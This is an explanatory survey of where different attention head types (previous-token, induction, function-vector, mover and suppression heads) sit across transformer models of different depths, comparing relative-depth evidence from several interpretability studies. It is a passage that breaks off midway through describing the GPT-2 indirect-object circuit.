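# Where attention head types sit in a transformer's depth, and whether inference runs in universal stages

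## Layers, heads and how depth is compared between models

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and the largest has 48. Every layer contains attention heads, small units that copy information from one token position to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, have found heads with recognisable functions, and they tend to find each kind in a particular part of the stack.

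These findings come from models of very different depth. In a model with four times as many layers, heads of a given type might sit proportionally higher, at the same layer, or somewhere else. A broader question is whether every model processes its input through the same stages in the same order. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose four such stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, and other researchers propose three.

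### The layer and the residual stream

One layer, or block, consists of an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions; the MLP works on each position separately. Number the layers from 0 to L−1 and write hₗ for the vectors that enter layer l. The two updates, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out in nearly this form, are:

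uₗ = hₗ + Attnₗ(Norm(hₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = uₗ + MLPₗ(Norm(uₗ))

Norm rescales each token's vector. The starting vector h₀ is the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more, multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

Both updates are additions, so a layer never replaces its input. If aₖ and mₖ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer k, then the vector entering layer l is

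hₗ = h₀ + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₗ₋₁ + mₗ₋₁).

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a head in layer 40 can directly use something that layer 2 wrote. Heads that work together can therefore be close together or far apart in the model's depth.

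Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, does not follow the two equations exactly. As Lad and colleagues point out, it runs attention and MLP in parallel, whereas GPT-2 and Llama run them one after the other. In Pythia both sublayers read hₗ, so an MLP cannot use the output of the attention heads in its own layer, which only becomes available one layer later.

### What a head reads and writes

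At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting attention weights as A = softmax(QᵀK / √d), where d is the width of the head. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head moves.

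Elhage and colleagues give typical attention head widths of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands. Different heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with one another.

Papers label heads by layer and number, so that L5H1 is head 1 in layer 5. The types that matter most here are these:

- A previous-token head attends to the token immediately before the current one.
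- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr".
- A function-vector head has an output that encodes the task shown by examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word.
- A mover head copies a chosen earlier token to the last position as the predicted answer. Name movers do this with people's names.
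- A suppression head lowers the probability of a token that appeared earlier. Negative name movers and copy-suppression heads belong to this type.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives most of a head's attention but contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, treat a head that attends to a sink as an approximate "no-op", because the value vector it copies is close to zero. The same head can be active on some text and idle on other text. For example, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attend to the first token whenever they find no match.

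The labels are also a matter of degree. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes heads with intermediate induction scores, between 0.15 and 0.45, which respond to earlier patterns without copying them perfectly. The cut-off a researcher chooses affects how many heads count as induction heads, and so their average depth.

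### Why some order is forced

The heads of layer l read hₗ, which contains only the embedding and the outputs of layers 0 to l−1. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot use one another's output. Any computation where one attention step depends on another therefore needs two layers.

Induction is such a job. In a text of the form A B … A, the model should predict B. At the second A, the induction head has to locate B, but B's embedding doesn't contain the token that came before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the difficulty as B and the second A starting with no shared information. A previous-token head solves this by recording in the residual stream at B's position that the preceding token was A. The induction head, in a later layer, computes its keys from such records and its query from the current token, so the query for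 A matches the key at B and the head copies B. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the earlier head's output enters through the keys. Composition through queries (Q-composition) also changes where the later head attends, while composition through values (V-composition) changes what information it moves.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the text. Their proof uses a puzzle from communication theory. Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds an index, and Bob must name the bit at that index after one message from Alice. A protocol that always works needs a message of at least k bits. They turn the puzzle into an induction prompt by alternating Alice's bits with marker tokens, and Bob's index decides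 which marker matches the final token. In a one-layer transformer, Alice's bits affect each head's final output only through an average and a normalising number. Alice could send those to Bob, and Bob could finish the calculation. The message would take about h·m·p bits, for h heads, embedding width m and p bits of numerical precision, so h·m·p has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

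Elhage and colleagues mention an alternative to the previous-token route, in which models that store position embeddings in the residual stream can do arithmetic on positions. The theorem covers any positional encoding, so this algorithm also needs more than one layer unless the model is very large. The limit applies to the standard form of attention, however, and *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) investigates whether a slightly altered attention mechanism could perform induction in one layer.

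In small trained models, previous-token heads come before induction heads, as predicted. In the two-layer model of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), layer 0 heads became previous-token heads and layer 1 heads became induction heads at the same time as the loss dropped. The pairing need not be one to one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) identifies three previous-token heads in the first layer of a small model, and each was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads in the next layer to above-chance performance.

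This argument fixes the order of the heads but barely constrains their position. In a 48-layer model, it rules out an induction head in layer 0 but permits one in any of the other 47 layers, provided a suitable head comes before it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* lists previous-token heads L1H0, L2H3 and L2H5 feeding induction heads L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, several layers later. The gap is wider in the model that *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines, which computes its keys and values from a shared compressed vector. Its previous-token heads occupy layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads sit in layer 12. The authors hypothesize that the compression pushes the induction heads together.

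### Relative depth and three possibilities for a deeper model

To compare positions across models, researchers convert a layer number into a fraction of the stack. The convention here is

relative depth = layer / (L−1),

which gives 0 for the first layer and 1 for the last. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses this formula to compare models of 28 and 36 layers. Layer 22 of the first is at 22/27, or 0.81, and layer 23 of the second at 23/35, or 0.66, although the raw numbers are almost the same. The paper warns that two layers at equal relative depth need not perform the same computation. The formula lines up the axes and nothing more.

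Other papers express depth differently. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) divides the layer index by the total number of layers, L. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) numbers layers from 1 and takes the activations at the end of each. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give depth in percentages. The differences are largest in shallow models. Layer 5 of 12 has relative depth 0.45 by the formula above, 0.42 when dividing by 12, and 0.50 when also counting from 1. For layer 21 of 48, the three methods give values between 0.44 and 0.46.

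Suppose, then, that a type of head sits at layer 5 in a 12-layer model. There are three possibilities for a 48-layer model.

The type may keep its relative depth of 5/11, which would put it around layer 21 (5/11 of 47). This would happen if a deeper model stretched the same computation over more layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives evidence for this from small transformers of several depths trained on the same synthetic data. The layer-by-layer profile of similarity kept its shape as the depth changed, though models below a minimum depth predicted less well. Among full-sized models, Wolfram and Schein found that layers at proportionally similar depths represent texts in similar ways. But both results concern the activations of whole layers, and one type of head might not keep its relative depth even if the pattern holds for whole layers.

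The type may instead stay at the same absolute layer, layer 5, which is now at a relative depth of 5/47, or 0.11. This would make sense for a head that requires only simple information, such as a previous-token head. It uses only information about which position comes before the current one, and that is available from the start, however many layers the model has.

The head type may also follow neither rule and appear at layer 12, between the two predictions, or at several depths at once. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of heads at several depths, in a model deepened during training by copying blocks of layers. Most of its strongest induction heads come from copies of early ones and recur at regular intervals through the layers, so no single layer number describes their position.

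It can be hard to tell whether a head type stays at the same layer number or the same relative depth across models with different numbers of layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) locates the strongest previous-token head in three models. It is L3H2 in Pythia 160M, which has 12 layers, and L5H2 in Pythia 410M, which has 24, so its relative depth falls from 0.27 to 0.22. Constant relative depth would have put the head in layer 6 of the larger model, and constant absolute depth in layer 3. In the third model, which has 124 million parameters, the head is L6H9. If that model has 12 layers like GPT-2 small, which is the same size, the head's relative depth is 0.55, twice that in the 12-layer Pythia model. With only one head per model, the variation between model families obscures any effect of depth.

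Rounding also makes the comparison less precise. One layer is 0.09 of a 12-layer model, so moving the head in the worked example from layer 5 to layer 6 shifts the prediction for 48 layers from 21 to about 26. A large ratio between the depths helps, as does averaging over many heads. Parameter count is a poor substitute for depth. Of the models that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Pythia 410M has 24 layers and Pythia 1B only 16, while the 2.8B and 6.9B versions both have 32.

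A stage is a contiguous range of layers that do one kind of work. The weaker claim about stages is that they occur in the same order in every model but can differ in length, so a deeper model might have most of its extra layers in one stage. The stronger claim is that the stage boundaries also fall at the same fractions of depth in every model. Only the stronger claim implies that a head type tied to one stage will stay within the same band of relative depth.

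### Tools for testing what a layer does

Layer deletion skips a layer, setting hₗ₊₁ equal to hₗ, to test whether the model depends on that layer's contribution. A layer swap runs layer l+1 before layer l, without retraining, to test whether the model depends on the order of the two layers.

Ablation means disabling a component, such as a layer or a single head. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, which for a whole layer is the same as deleting it. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of texts. Yin and Steinhardt prefer mean ablation for heads because zeros can produce inputs to later layers unlike any that occurred in training, though their findings held under other methods. Lad and colleagues used zero ablation for whole layers so that the results would be comparable with those of their swaps. A small effect from either method does not prove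 that the component had no function, since later layers can sometimes compensate for its loss.

Researchers often measure the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after the intervention. For an original distribution P and an altered distribution Q over the possible next tokens, the divergence is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all tokens x. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an intervention changed both to 0.5, the divergence would be 0.37 using the natural logarithm.

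The logit lens reads a provisional prediction from an intermediate layer without intervening in the model's computation. It applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at that layer, skipping the remaining layers. The KL divergence between this prediction and the final one shows how close the two are. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published the method in 2020. It works best in later layers because training fits the output matrix to the last layer's vectors. In an earlier layer, an uninformative reading may mean that the residual stream contains no prediction yet, or that it encodes one in a form the matrix cannot decode. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer to reduce this problem.

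## Induction, previous-token and function-vector heads from 1 to 48 layers

Researchers have located induction heads across a wider range of model depths than any other type of head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed them through training in models of up to 40 layers. Yin and Steinhardt later compared them with function-vector heads in models of 6 to 48 layers. Both teams were trying to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt, so they wrote little about where the heads sit. Papers from 2026 add exact layer numbers for individual heads, but for fewer models.

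### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic define an induction head by two behaviors on repeated random text. The head finds the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and makes that token more likely as the next prediction (copying). They use random tokens so that a head can't score well by relying on word pairs that are common in ordinary text.

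To measure prefix matching, they draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeat the sequence four times and put a start-of-text token in front. Suppose the seventh token is "lamp" and the eighth is "river". When the head reaches "lamp" in a later repeat, they measure how much attention it pays to "river" in the earlier repeats. The score averages these attention weights over the tokens and over ten such sequences.

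A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, compares how much the head's output directly raises the attended token's logit with how much it raises the logits of all the tokens in the sequence. For previous-token heads, Olsson and colleagues average the attention from each token to the one before it on ordinary training text.

### From one layer to forty

An appendix to the paper gives the positions of induction heads in small and full-scale models. The small models have up to six layers, and some have only attention sublayers while others also have MLPs. The full-scale models have between 4 and 40 layers. The relative depths below are calculated from these positions.

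| Models | Layers | Where most induction heads form | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 2 to 6 | Last layer | 1.00 |
| Small, with MLPs | 5 | Second-to-last (layer 3) | 0.75 |
| Small, with MLPs | 6 | Second-to-last (layer 4) | 0.80 |
| Full-scale | 24 | Before the halfway point | Below 0.5 |
| Full-scale | 40 | Before the halfway point | Below 0.5 |

Constant relative depth does not fit this pattern. Layer 4 of the 6-layer model corresponds to layer 18 of 24 and layer 31 of 40, but most induction heads in those two models are below layers 12 and 20, respectively. A constant distance from the output fits even worse, since it would put them in layers 22 and 38. Constant absolute depth is harder to rule out from the appendix alone, because "before the halfway point" includes both layer 4 and layer 19.

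The shallowest models should be given little weight, because an induction head has almost no choice of position in them. It needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so its lowest possible relative depth in an L-layer model is 1/(L−1). That is 1.00 with two layers, 0.50 with three, 0.20 with six and 0.03 with forty. Olsson and colleagues also trained one- and two-layer models in which each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which gave it the information it would otherwise need from a previous-token head. The sharp improvement in in-context learning shifted to match the change in when induction heads could form. This supports the view that induction heads have a minimum depth because they need two attention steps.

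In the attention-only models with three to six layers, induction heads could have formed before the last layer, but they still formed at the very end. This is possibly because an induction head's output already amounts to a prediction, and further layers without MLPs can do little more with it. If so, the 1.00 in the table is due as much to the missing MLPs as to the small number of layers.

The two groups differ in more than depth. In the full-scale models, the width of the residual stream is 128 times the number of layers, so the 40-layer model is ten times as wide as the 4-layer one. It also has 13 billion parameters, compared with 13 million. Some of the full-scale heads can attend only to a window of recent tokens. The drop from 0.80 to below 0.5 may therefore be partly due to width or parameter count.

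In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum applied the same criterion to public models and found likely induction heads "mostly starting in the mid-depth region". His examples include L21H20 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and L12H0 in GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32. Their relative depths are 0.45 and 0.39. The GPT-2 XL head is evidence against induction heads staying at the same absolute layer, since none of the small models has a layer 21.

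### Function-vector heads in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They scored every attention head separately for induction and for the function-vector role.

For the induction score, they repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens once, writing r₁ … r₅₀ for the first pass and r′₁ … r′₅₀ for the second. For a head a, the score is

S_I(a, r) = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to 50,

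where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention the head pays from a token in the second pass to the token that followed it in the first. They average over 1,000 random sequences and divide by the total attention, which gives a value between 0 and 1. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01. This is almost the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues, but it has no copying test to go with it.

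The function-vector score measures an effect on the model's answers. Yin and Steinhardt took the procedure from Todd and colleagues, who introduced function vectors in 2024. Take the task of giving opposites. A prompt lists ten worked examples, such as "hot" with "cold", and ends with a new word. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Run the model on many such prompts and average the head's output. Call this average āᵗ, for task t.
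2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" might now appear with "small" and the examples no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt p̃ with the head's output replaced by āᵗ, and see how much the probability of the correct answer y rises.

The function-vector score of head a is S_FV(a | p̃) = f(p̃ | a := āᵗ)[y] − f(p̃)[y], where f(·)[y] is the probability the model gives to y. A high score means the head's average output carries enough information about the task to make up for useless examples. The score is averaged over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

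Most heads score low on both the induction and function-vector measures, so Yin and Steinhardt classify the top 2% on each as the model's induction heads and function-vector heads. Across the twelve models, induction heads generally appear in early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function-vector heads may perform a more abstract computation, but they call this speculative.

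The paper plots the average layer of each set of heads as a dotted line without giving its value, so it supports only the approximate descriptions "early-middle" and "slightly deeper". This is still evidence against heads staying at the same absolute depth in every model, which would put the induction heads of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL near the bottom.

How precise an average can be depends on the number of heads behind it. The 2% rule selects very few in the shallow models:

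| Layers | Models | Attention heads | Heads in the top 2% | One layer, in relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pythia 70M | 48 | about 1 | 0.20 |
| 12 | Pythia 160M, GPT-2 small | 144 | about 3 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Pythia 1B | 128 | about 3 | 0.07 |
| 24 | Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B, GPT-2 medium | 384 | about 8 | 0.04 |
| 32 | Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | about 20 | 0.03 |
| 36 | GPT-2 large | 720 | about 14 | 0.03 |
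| 48 | GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 24 | 0.02 |

In Pythia 70M, the "average layer" is the layer of a single head, and choosing the second-ranked head instead could move it by 0.20 or more, so a gap described as slight would be hard to detect. The rule also selects the top 2% of heads, however weak they are. Function-vector scores were very low in Pythia 70M and Llama 2, so the positions of the top heads in those two models are weaker evidence of where such heads belong.

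Few heads are both induction and function-vector heads. Seven of the twelve models have none, and in the others 5 to 15% of the induction heads are also function-vector heads. But in most models the function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads rank similarly high on the function-vector score. Some of the gap in depth may therefore come from how the 2% rule divides heads that perform both functions to some degree.

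Yin and Steinhardt also summed the average outputs of the top function-vector heads for a task and inserted the result into the residual stream one third of the way through each model, at layer 2 of the 6-layer model and layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. The prompts had shuffled answers. In most models, though not in Pythia 2.8B, this recovered most of the accuracy that the model has with intact examples. The layers above the first third can evidently use the task information in models of very different depth. Because the test used only one insertion point per model, it can't show that one third is the best place in each.

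Yin and Steinhardt found both induction and function-vector heads in models of every size they studied, in roughly the same order through the layers, but the relative importance of the two types changed with size. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell about as much as when they disabled random heads, at least in models above 1 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads did much more damage, and the difference grew with model size. In Pythia 70M, the two types had similar effects. Yin and Steinhardt take this shift towards function-vector heads as evidence against strong claims of universality.

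### Heads that change type during training

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads at eight of the many training checkpoints released for each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rise sharply and then level off or decline a little. Function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000, and their scores climb gradually until the end of training.

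Many of the heads that were function-vector heads at the end of training began as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores matched those of the dedicated induction heads, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector head that turned into an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction helps the function-vector mechanism develop. The model learns induction first because it is simpler, then replaces it in some heads once the function-vector mechanism works better. This fits the finding that heads change from induction to function-vector heads but not back, though some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The second is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But disabling function-vector heads with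 no notable induction score still does a lot of harm, so doing both jobs cannot be what matters most. Yin and Steinhardt favour neither explanation outright, and suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

A head's function can change during training while its layer stays fixed, so the average depth of induction heads depends on when in training researchers measure it. If the induction heads that become function-vector heads lie slightly deeper than those that remain, as function-vector heads generally do, the average induction head should become shallower over time.

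Other changes go in the opposite direction. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads through training in three 16-layer models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Of all the heads in either the initial or the final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. In Pythia 1B, L4H4 and L5H7 were the leading heads at the start. L5H7 then weakened to the cut-off for counting as an induction head, while L7H0, which initially showed no induction, became one of the three final induction heads. OLMo 1B gained L12H8 late in training. OLMoE lost its two strongest early heads, in layers 6 and 7, and strengthened one in layer 9. The heads named here that emerged or strengthened later are all in layer 7 or above.

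Xu also found that some heads that no longer passed the test for induction had begun attending to the attention sink, and disabling these no longer affected induction. Others had begun attending to earlier copies of the current token, and the model still relied on them for induction. Xu's categories do not include function-vector heads, so some of these changes may be the conversions that Yin and Steinhardt describe.

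### Copying a token or copying a word

"Induction head" may also cover two jobs done at different depths. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name. Models split many words into several tokens, so "waxwing" becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A token-copying head copies one token at a time, while a concept-copying head attends to the end of the word, where the model tends to store its meaning, and copies the word as a unit.

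To find concept copiers, Feucht and colleagues use a prompt with random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again with "w" at the end. They record a head's output at the token just before the second "w". Next, they run the model on a corrupted prompt, with different tokens in the first half, and insert the recorded output at the same position. If c₂ is the second piece of the word ("ax" in this case), the head's score is

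P(c₂ | corrupted prompt with the head's output inserted) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt),

which they average over 1,024 names and other multi-token phrases. Since c₂ is two tokens ahead of the insertion point, a head that raises its probability is probably carrying more than the next token. For the token-copying score they replace the word with random tokens and measure the probability of the very next one.

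Feucht and colleagues did this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B and looked at the 16 highest-scoring heads of each kind. The concept copiers cluster in mid-early layers, while the token copiers are scattered through the stack, more often in late layers. Few heads rank highly on both scores. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the concept copiers made the model less accurate at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. When the token copiers were disabled instead, it failed to copy nonsense and tended to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated exactly.

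The late position of the token-copying heads is surprising, because copying the next token is the classic function of an induction head, and Yin and Steinhardt place induction heads in early-middle layers. Both studies include Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the discrepancy. But Yin and Steinhardt measure where a head attends, while Feucht and colleagues measure how its output affects the prediction. In Llama 2 7B, the token-copying score correlates with attention to the next token at only 0.63, and the concept-copying score correlates with attention to the end of the word at 0.44.

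This kind of causal score may also favour late heads. On the uncorrupted prompt, a late head reads a residual stream to which many earlier heads have already contributed, so its output partly depends on their work. When that output is inserted into the run on the corrupted prompt, the score attributes the earlier heads' contribution to the late head.

All four models have 32 layers, so these results cannot show whether either type keeps its relative depth in a deeper model. But the two types have different depth profiles in these models, so a study that averaged them together would not describe either one accurately.

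### Named heads in seven models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* and *Through the Bottleneck* name individual heads, so readers can calculate relative depths directly. The 124-million-parameter model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* has 12 layers, like GPT-2 small. The same paper covers the three models that Xu, its author, followed through training.

| Model | Layers | Strongest previous-token head | Relative depth | Induction heads named | Relative depth |
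|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 12 | L6H9 | 0.55 | L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8, L8H10 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | L3H2 | 0.27 | L5H0, L8H2 | 0.45, 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | L3H5 | 0.20 | L4H4, L7H0, L7H1 | 0.27–0.47 |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | L11H10 | 0.73 | L2H11, L4H12, L12H8 | 0.13–0.80 |
| OLMoE | 16 | L8H10 | 0.53 | L5H10, L7H0, L9H8, L12H14 | 0.33–0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | L5H2 | 0.22 | 11 heads, including L7H1, L8H6, L11H14 | 0.30–0.48 (those named) |
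| Latent-attention model, 114M | 24 | L3H3 | 0.13 | Five heads in layer 12 | 0.52 |

In the three Pythia models, the strongest previous-token head is at a relative depth between 0.20 and 0.27. This is only weak evidence of constant relative depth, because the heads are in layers 3, 3 and 5, and a shift of one layer either way would change the conclusion. The Pythia induction heads look closer to constant absolute depth. The two in the 12-layer model are at layer 6.5 on average. The same relative depth in the 24-layer model would be about layer 14, but the named heads there are in layers 7, 8 and 11. This is a hint at most, because eight more heads in the 24-layer model also pass the test.

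Outside the Pythia family the pattern disappears. Three models with 16 layers have their strongest previous-token head at relative depths of 0.20, 0.53 and 0.73. The number of layers can't explain this spread, since it is the same in all three. The models differ in training data and architecture, and each comes from a single training run.

In OLMo 1B, the strongest previous-token head, L11H10, is in layer 11, but two of the three induction heads are in layers 2 and 4, too early to use its output. These two must depend on weaker previous-token heads in earlier layers, which OLMo 1B has in layers 0 and 1. When Xu disabled all nine previous-token heads, accuracy on the induction test fell from 1.00% to zero. In Pythia 1B, disabling eight heads reduced it from 4.05% to zero, and in OLMoE from 4.80% to 0.30%. The starting accuracies are low because the model must predict an exact random token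 after a long stretch of filler.

The latent-attention model, which compresses keys and values, has all its induction heads in a single layer, layer 12 of 24. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this design, multi-head latent attention, to save memory. Layer 12 is almost exactly the middle, which roughly agrees with the larger models above. The concentration in one layer is unusual, since OLMoE's four induction heads span seven layers. But the compression may not be the cause, because the authors did not train a matching model with standard attention. They compared their model with those of Olsson and colleagues, which differ in size, data and much else.

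The five heads also score only 0.19 to 0.25, which would count as intermediate in the earlier study of partial induction heads, though the two papers use different tests. *Through the Bottleneck* measured attention on 50 short passages of children's stories, which give a head fewer chances to show induction than repeated random tokens do. The paper places the previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5, but the second-strongest one in its own list is L10H6, at a relative depth of 0.43.

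### Changing the score and the cut-off

In OLMo 1B, the average depth of the induction heads depends heavily on the cut-off used to select them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* scores heads by selectivity, which is a head's attention to the target position relative to a baseline for other positions. With a cut-off of 100 times the baseline, OLMo 1B has two induction heads, L2H11 and L4H12, at an average relative depth of 0.20. At 50 times, L12H8 also qualifies and the average doubles to 0.40. Disabling the first two heads lowers accuracy on the induction test to 0.05%, and disabling L12H8 as well lowers it no further, so 0.20 is the better description for this test. OLMoE is less sensitive to the cut-off, because 30 and 50 select the same four heads. In Pythia 1B, the number of heads rises from 3 at a cut-off of 50 to 6 at 30 and 11 at 10.

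Picking out the single strongest head is even riskier. The paper gives the baseline as 1/(T−k), for T tokens and k target positions. With 256 tokens, that would limit selectivity to about 255, but the reported values for previous-token heads run from thousands into the millions, so the baseline is presumably the head's average attention to other positions. If so, a head with 99.9% of its attention on the previous token scores ten times as high as one with 99%, although they do practically the same thing.

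Averaging the four strongest previous-token heads that the paper lists for each of the 16-layer models gives a different picture from the table:

| Model | Strongest head | Average of the top four |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| OLMoE | 0.53 | 0.37 |

OLMo 1B moves from the deepest of the three to the shallowest, and most of the difference between the models disappears. This also fits the paper's remark that previous-token heads are concentrated in the first four layers.

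A percentage rule has a different weakness: it selects more heads as the total grows, while the induction groups in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* contain 3 to 11 heads and do not grow in proportion to the total. In Pythia 1B both methods select three heads, but in a model with 1,024 heads the 2% rule selects 20. If the number of strong induction heads stays small in larger models too, weak heads will make up a growing share of the selection and pull the average depth towards their own. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) used other percentages in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabling the top 1% and 3% of heads by prefix-matching score in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. For Llama 3 8B that is about 10 or 31 heads.

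Scores based only on attention can also include the wrong heads. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes as induction heads do but lower the probability of the token they attend to. These heads don't meet their definition of an induction head, which requires copying, but Yin and Steinhardt's induction score would include them if they ranked high enough. Because these heads appeared only in the deeper models, they could distort a comparison across depths.

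*Some common confusion about induction heads* objects more broadly that a head's behaviour on repeated random tokens is weak evidence of what it does on ordinary text. The essay also distinguishes the behaviour from the mechanism and notes that the textbook mechanism is incomplete even in a two-layer model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, quantified this in a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In a two-layer attention-only model, he replaced a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the preceding token and recovered 99% of the loss caused by disabling the head. For an induction head, a simple rule of attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Previous-token heads thus fit their label much better than induction heads do, and their measured positions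 should be easier to reproduce.

In two of the larger models, though, the heads that pass the random-token test also matter on real text. Disabling the four OLMoE heads harmed the model's predictions of repeated words in web text far more than disabling random heads in the same layers did. Disabling Pythia 410M's induction heads had an effect in the same direction.

Even a perfect score would not remove the effect of chance in training. Xu trained six copies of an 8-layer model that differed only in their random seed. All six learned to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text, a task similar to induction. In one copy, retrieval depended on four heads in layer 0. Disabling them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while disabling all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 made almost no difference. In the other five copies, the method picked out heads in layers 5 to 7, although at least one of those copies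 also depended on layer 0 heads. The first layer may be more usable for retrieval than for true induction, since a head can probably recognise a codeword from its embedding alone, without a previous-token head. Still, the picked heads ranged in relative depth from 0 to 1.00 with the same architecture and training data. Every other model with named heads here comes from a single training run, so a difference between a 12-layer and a 24-layer model could be partly due to the seed.

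## Mover and suppression heads in the GPT-2 name circuit and larger models

Induction heads also belong to a longer chain of heads that GPT-2 small uses to predict which of two people's names comes next. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this chain through 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The chain ends with the mover and suppression heads, which are all in the last three of the model's 12 layers.

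### From two names to one

The task is to complete a sentence with one of two names. For example, one prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to". The model should then predict "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule for finding the answer is to ignore the name that occurs twice and output the other one. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit (the score before conversion into a probability) than the repeated name in 99.3% of such prompts. The average difference across all prompts is 3.56.

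Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, while holding the other heads fixed. If the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" changed a lot, the head had a direct effect on the answer. They then looked for the heads that feed into those heads, and so on down the stack. In the order in which information flows, the steps are:

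1. At "went", the previous-token heads record that the preceding token was "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "went", using the record from step 1. Both add a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where.
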